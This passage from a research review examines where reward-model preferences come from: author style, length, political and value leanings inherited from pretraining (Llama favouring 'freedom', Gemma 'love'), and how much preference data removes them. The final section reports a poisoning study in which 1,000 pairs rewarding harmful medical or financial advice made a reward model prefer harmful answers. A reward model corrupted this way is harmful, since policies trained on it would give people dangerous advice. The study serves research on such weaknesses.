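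The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict these probabilities from features of the answers and users, and estimated each feature's contribution. In PRISM, the most important feature was which language model wrote each answer. Its average contribution was 0.44 on pairs the reward models weren't trained on, compared with 0.36 for length and complexity and 0.11 for how strongly the user preferred the chosen answer. The reward models weren't given the names of the language models, so they must have responded to something in the text.

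Recognizing which language model wrote an answer can help a reward model. The reward models' ranking of the 21 language models was close to the users' ranking, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.85, so favoring the more popular model's answer was often right. It failed when the less popular model's answer was better, and reward models that hadn't seen such a pair in training did especially badly on it. Length caused similar errors. The reward models handled new pairs well when the better answer was longer, but had to memorize many of the exceptions, including some in which the better answer was a single word.

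Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote every answer in the second dataset, so identifying the author couldn't help the reward models. They picked up on other peculiarities of the data instead, including differences between people recruited in the first and second rounds of data collection.

This is good evidence that a reward model doesn't need to start from a finished chat model to learn an author's style or favour long answers, though SFT on the chosen answers may have encouraged some of these preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues also trained for three passes to make memorization easier to study, although accuracy on PRISM was highest after one (65%, compared with 63% after three). But they updated only a small set of added weights, about 2% of the model, which usually reduces memorization. A smaller experiment with Llama 3.2 3B gave similar results.

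An older type of model shows the same tendency. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied two reward models from the Open Assistant project. Both were built on DeBERTa V3 Large, a pretrained model with 435 million parameters that had never been trained as a chat assistant. One was trained on three datasets of summaries, answers and instructions, and the other on the same datasets plus Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons.

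The researchers used GPT-4 to label the answers in HH-RLHF for 19 features, then estimated how much each feature added to the reward. The reward model trained without HH-RLHF gave eloquent answers 1.40 points more than comparable answers that weren't eloquent. Training with HH-RLHF reduced this bonus to 0.81 and changed the effect of harmlessness from −0.85 to +2.09.

Revel and colleagues then used Mistral 7B to rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while trying to preserve their meaning. The second reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Removing a positive tone from the chosen answer and adding one to the rejected answer each raised the odds of an error by 12% to 13%. The effect is modest, but it occurred in a model with no chat post-training.

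### What a direct test would need

None of these studies compares length or formatting bias between reward models trained from the base and chat versions of the same model. Malik and colleagues trained suitable reward models in 2025, using both versions of Llama and Qwen and the same data. Researchers could score restyled answers like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues with these models, divide each model's scores by their standard deviation, and compare the margins.

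A hundred questions per feature would probably be too few. If a reward model prefers the restyled answer about half the time, that rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and two reward models would have to differ by around 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 questions, a difference of 4 or 5 points would be enough. The test would also need several training runs per checkpoint to account for differences between random seeds.

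Testing whether reward models prefer their own chat model's phrasing is harder, because any model that rewrites an answer adds some of its own style. One solution would be to have Llama Instruct, Tülu 3 and Qwen Instruct each paraphrase the same human-written answers, then discard any paraphrase that changed the content. If reward models trained from Llama Instruct favoured Llama Instruct's paraphrases more than reward models trained from Tülu 3 or the Llama base model did, the preference would have to come from Meta's post-training. If the reward model trained from the Llama base model favoured them just as much, pretraining would be the more likely source.

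The size of the preference dataset should vary too. An inherited preference might be strong after 10,000 pairs and negligible after 350,000, in which case it would matter mainly to developers with little data. Including a dataset in which each style appears equally often in the chosen and rejected answers would also help. Training on this data would not favor either style, so any consistent preference that remained would be easier to attribute to the starting checkpoint.

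## Values that come from pretraining

A reward model trained from a base model doesn't inherit a chat model's preferences, but it may still keep opinions from the pretraining text unless training on the preference data removes them.

### Reward models trained from base models

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models from three Pythia base models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained them on pairs of true and false statements instead of human preferences, using four datasets of scientific, encyclopedic and everyday facts. They then used the reward models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning position on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and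 the gap usually grew with model size.

The training data don't easily explain the reward models' left lean. At most about 2% of any dataset was political, and Fulay and colleagues removed that part before training. They also trained a simple model that used only three-word sequences, to check whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared phrasing. It showed a similar lean for just one dataset, which GPT-4 and Gemini had written. Pretraining is an obvious possible cause, but they left the question open. They also cite earlier research in which base models leaned further right than fine-tuned ones, which suggests that the reward models didn't simply inherit the opinions a base model would express.

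An average bias score can make a reward model look more neutral than it is. The Pythia reward models favoured left-leaning statements on labour unions but right-leaning ones on the death penalty. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, similarly found that leading reward models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but favoured those about gender and professions. These tendencies cancelled out, leaving some overall bias scores near zero. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models' opinions on controversial topics with those of demographic groups and found that they matched several groups poorly.

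*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives better evidence that pretraining itself affects the scores. The researchers pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. The copies of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial weights and which part of the same text collection they trained on. For each task, the researchers then trained five reward models from every copy, again with different seeds.

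On summaries like those in the training data, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points. But they often disagreed about which of 16 new summaries was best. Two reward models from the same pretrained copy picked the same summary 57% to 70% of the time, depending on size, compared with 39% to 45% for two from different copies. Chance agreement would be 6%.

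None of the T5 copies had been through chat training, and all the reward models learned from the same preference pairs, so the extra disagreement must have come from pretraining. The preference data evidently left many rankings undecided, and the starting weights helped determine them. However, these differences came from the random seed, and Eisenstein and colleagues didn't test whether they were related to values.

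Averaging the scores of several reward models cancels some of these accidental errors. When 3B reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, the chosen summary beat the SFT model's ordinary output 85.3% of the time with one reward model, 87.3% with five built on the same pretrained model, and 90.0% with five built on separately pretrained models. All the models shared some errors, which averaging couldn't remove.

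### Scoring every one-word answer

Base models from different companies differ in much more than a random seed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these differences lead to different values in reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

They used exhaustive token search, which Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. The researcher gives the reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with a single token as the complete answer, and records the score. The researcher repeats this for every token in the vocabulary, then sorts the tokens by score. The search is feasible because Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma about 256,000. Two-token answers would require about 16 billion scores for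 Llama alone.

In a 2025 study, a small Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and some of its lowest to slurs and "Hitler". Of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based one scored variants of "Love" highest and the Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across ten reward models, model family accounted for 27% of the variation in how much their token rankings differed.

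In their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues measured this contrast with a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. It lists words for agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("friends", "family"). The researchers tested the same ten reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 versions of the question, 27 about the best thing and 27 about the worst.

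When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based reward models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The family averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The two families therefore overlap a lot: if the ranks followed a normal distribution, a random value from the family with the higher average would exceed one from the other family only 61% or 62% of the time.

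The difference is also relative, since both Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models averaged more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The reversal matters because the 2025 study had found that reward models give common words higher scores. If Gemma-based reward models scored "love" highly only because it was common in Gemma's pretraining text, they should have ranked it highly as the worst thing too. Results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less consistent. Gemma-based reward models ranked words about care higher for the best thing and lower for the worst, but they ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher for both. Llama-based ones did the same with words about authority. A preference that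 doesn't depend on the question probably reflects something other than values, perhaps how familiar the words are.

The ten reward models came from five developers, who used different data and methods. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. So this comparison alone can't show that the model family caused the difference.

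### The same split in the language models

If the difference comes from the starting weights, it should already be present before reward-model training. Christian and colleagues tested this by examining the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 nouns from the dictionary as answers to the 54 questions. In the chat versions, Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma did on questions about the best thing, while Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing.

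The pretrained versions showed the same pattern, which is the strongest evidence that the split began in pretraining. Based on the published test statistics, the combined effect of model, word type and question accounts for about 17% of the variation that other effects don't explain in the pretrained versions, and about 22% in the chat versions. Post-training may therefore have strengthened the difference a little.

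Christian and colleagues also describe the difference between two language models as a reward. Suppose reinforcement learning starts from a model π₁ and uses the reward *r* with a drift penalty of weight β. The best possible policy, π₂, then gives each answer *y* to prompt *x* the probability

$$\pi_2(y|x) = \frac{\pi_1(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

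$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_1(y|x)} + c(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. DPO relies on the same relationship. But the formula doesn't require π₂ to have come from π₁. If π₁ is Gemma and π₂ is Llama, *r* is the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

In practice, the raw formula gives extreme scores to tokens that neither model would ever write. If Gemma gives a fragment of computer code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. Suppose "Freedom" has a probability of 2% in Gemma and 40% in Llama. Its logarithm is only 3.0, although this is the difference a user would notice. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the difference by the average of the two probabilities, *p* for Gemma and *q* for Llama:

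$$\text{score} = \frac{p+q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

With this mixture-weighted score, "Freedom" gets 0.63 and the code fragment gets about 0.000000003.

To validate the score, they fine-tuned a Gemma chat model to answer with one of ten words, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and tested whether eight formulas could recover the words by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. The mixture-weighted score was among the best, and they preferred it because swapping the two models simply reverses the ranking.

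The table compares the Llama 3.2 3B chat model with three Gemma 2 chat models on the "greatest thing ever" question. Positive scores mean Llama favours the token, and negative scores mean Gemma does.

| Gemma model | "Freedom" | "Love" | Markdown bold marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.504 | −0.386 | −0.506 |
| 9B | 0.830 | −0.620 | −0.007 |
| 27B | 1.294 | −0.644 | −0.001 |

In the comparison with Gemma 2B, the pair of asterisks that begins bold text in Markdown has the lowest score, below "Love". Gemma 2B often starts its answer with this marker, so the score reflects formatting as well as values. The method considers only the first token, so a "Love" that follows the asterisks doesn't count toward the score for "Love". The marker almost disappears from the comparisons with the larger Gemma models, while the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" grows. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in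 all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models tested.

The other tokens fit the split less neatly. "Friend" is a communion word, but it ranks sixth among the tokens that Llama favours over Gemma 2B. "Har", which ranks seventh, could be the start of "Harmony", another communion word. The contrast between "freedom" and "love" is therefore sharper than the general one between agency and communion.

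### Training on identical data

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B chat models, using the same preference pairs, Bradley-Terry loss and settings for both. They used either about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection or subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. They trained each reward model for two passes through its data and saved a snapshot every 1,000 updates.

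With the Skywork data, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models was widest at the first snapshot. It then narrowed as the Gemma-based model ranked agency words such as "choice" higher and communion words such as "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model ranked "families" and "marriages" higher and "accuracy" lower. The models stopped converging about a third of the way through training, with part of the gap remaining.

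The amount of data mattered more than its source. After training on about 100,000 pairs, most of the difference between Llama and Gemma was gone. A developer with 10,000 pairs, as in HelpSteer2, would probably still see much of that difference, while one with the 350,000 pairs that Malik and colleagues used might see very little.

A reward model built from the Qwen 2.5 3B chat model favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based one did, and the preference was harder to train away. Its gap with the Llama-based model didn't narrow during training on the Skywork pairs and remained after 106,000 pairs from the other collection. The number of pairs needed to remove an inherited preference therefore depends on the models being compared, and could also differ for other values.

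The gap also persisted in two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method keeps the original word-predicting layer and penalizes changes that make the model worse at writing text. This may also preserve the original model's values, but Christian and colleagues didn't test this by training otherwise identical reward models without the penalty.

Their own training method may have had a similar but smaller effect. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Training all the weights might remove more of the inherited difference.

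Every reward model in the paper started from a chat model. The paper uses "base model" for the family a reward model belongs to, which can easily give the impression that it tested base checkpoints. A reward model trained from a Llama or Gemma base checkpoint would probably show the same split, because the two families' word probabilities already differed before post-training. But this is an inference, and the paper didn't compare base and chat starting points within a family to see which gives the stronger preference.

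*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of language models' reasoning errors, suggests a way to separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning. It describes "cross-tuning", in which researchers fine-tune different pretrained models on each other's instruction data. A bias probably comes from pretraining if it stays with the pretrained model whichever data it receives, and from instruction tuning if it follows the data. Researchers could cross-tune Llama and Gemma, then train reward models from the resulting checkpoints on the same preference pairs. A first step that takes less compute would be to run the token search on the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained from the Llama base, Tülu 3 and Llama Instruct, which share the same pretraining.

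### The limits of one-word answers

People rarely use reward models to score one-word answers. The training data are mostly full responses, so the score for a single token may not mean much. Some of the top tokens are strange. After training on the Skywork pairs, the Qwen-based reward model's top token was "ERCHANTABILITY", apparently a piece of "merchantability" from software licences. The Llama-based one ranked "groot" first and "LOVE" second, ahead of any variant of "freedom". The differences between model families in these experiments concern the typical rank of many words and don't necessarily determine which word comes first.

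Christian and colleagues acknowledge that short answers limit the questions they can ask, and that comparing models with different vocabularies requires care. But they note that the results held across all 54 prompts, and that the 2025 study found the same patterns in longer answers. That study used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens in an answer to raise its score. Researchers originally developed it to find text that defeats a chat model's safety training.

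The reply is only partly convincing. All 54 prompts are rewordings of two questions, about the best thing and the worst thing. The algorithm finds very high-scoring sequences, which may look nothing like the answers a policy would write. A more practical test would compare two sensible pieces of advice, for example to someone deciding whether to move away from family for a better job. If Llama-based reward models favoured taking the job more often than others did, a policy trained with one could learn to give different advice.

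### How easily later training changes values

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar pattern in policies. They asked models what a speaker would say about, for instance, a friend's cake that the speaker rates at one star out of five. The model chose among eight descriptions, some blunt and some evasive. The researchers then estimated how much weight the choices gave to three goals, using a formula from research on human politeness:

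$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}$$

The goals are to inform the listener, to make the listener feel good, and to come across as someone who balances honesty and kindness.

Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO or PPO, on either UltraFeedback or Anthropic's HH-RLHF, for eight runs in total. The biggest changes came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback increased the weight on informing and HH-RLHF the weight on kindness, but Qwen still put more weight on informing than Llama did. They conclude that the choice of model and its pretraining may matter more than the feedback data or the algorithm. However, both models had already been through their companies' post-training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of that post-training from those of pretraining.

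*Value Drifts* (2025) gives post-training a larger role. It reports that SFT largely establishes a language model's values and that preference training on common datasets then changes them little, because the chosen and rejected answers express similar values. When the researchers created pairs whose answers expressed very different values, preference training could override what the model had learned in SFT. If reward models behave similarly, one started from a chat checkpoint could inherit values from SFT as well as pretraining. That would also help explain why a preference for "love" or "freedom" survives training on tens of thousands of pairs, since few of those pairs are likely to require a choice between the two.

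Data aimed directly at a value can change a reward model quickly. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took two reward models from the second Skywork series, which had already been trained on 26 million preference pairs. They trained them on 1,000 more, in which the preferred answer gave harmful medical or financial advice. Before this training, the Llama-based model never scored the harmful answer higher in their test pairs. Afterwards, on seven other topics, it did so in 86% of pairs if it had been trained on the medical advice and 97% if it had been trained on the financial advice. Its RewardBench 2 score fell by only about 5 points.

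The change was weaker on questions further from the training topics. On pairs of answers written for open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher 17% of the time after medical training and 37% of the time after financial training.
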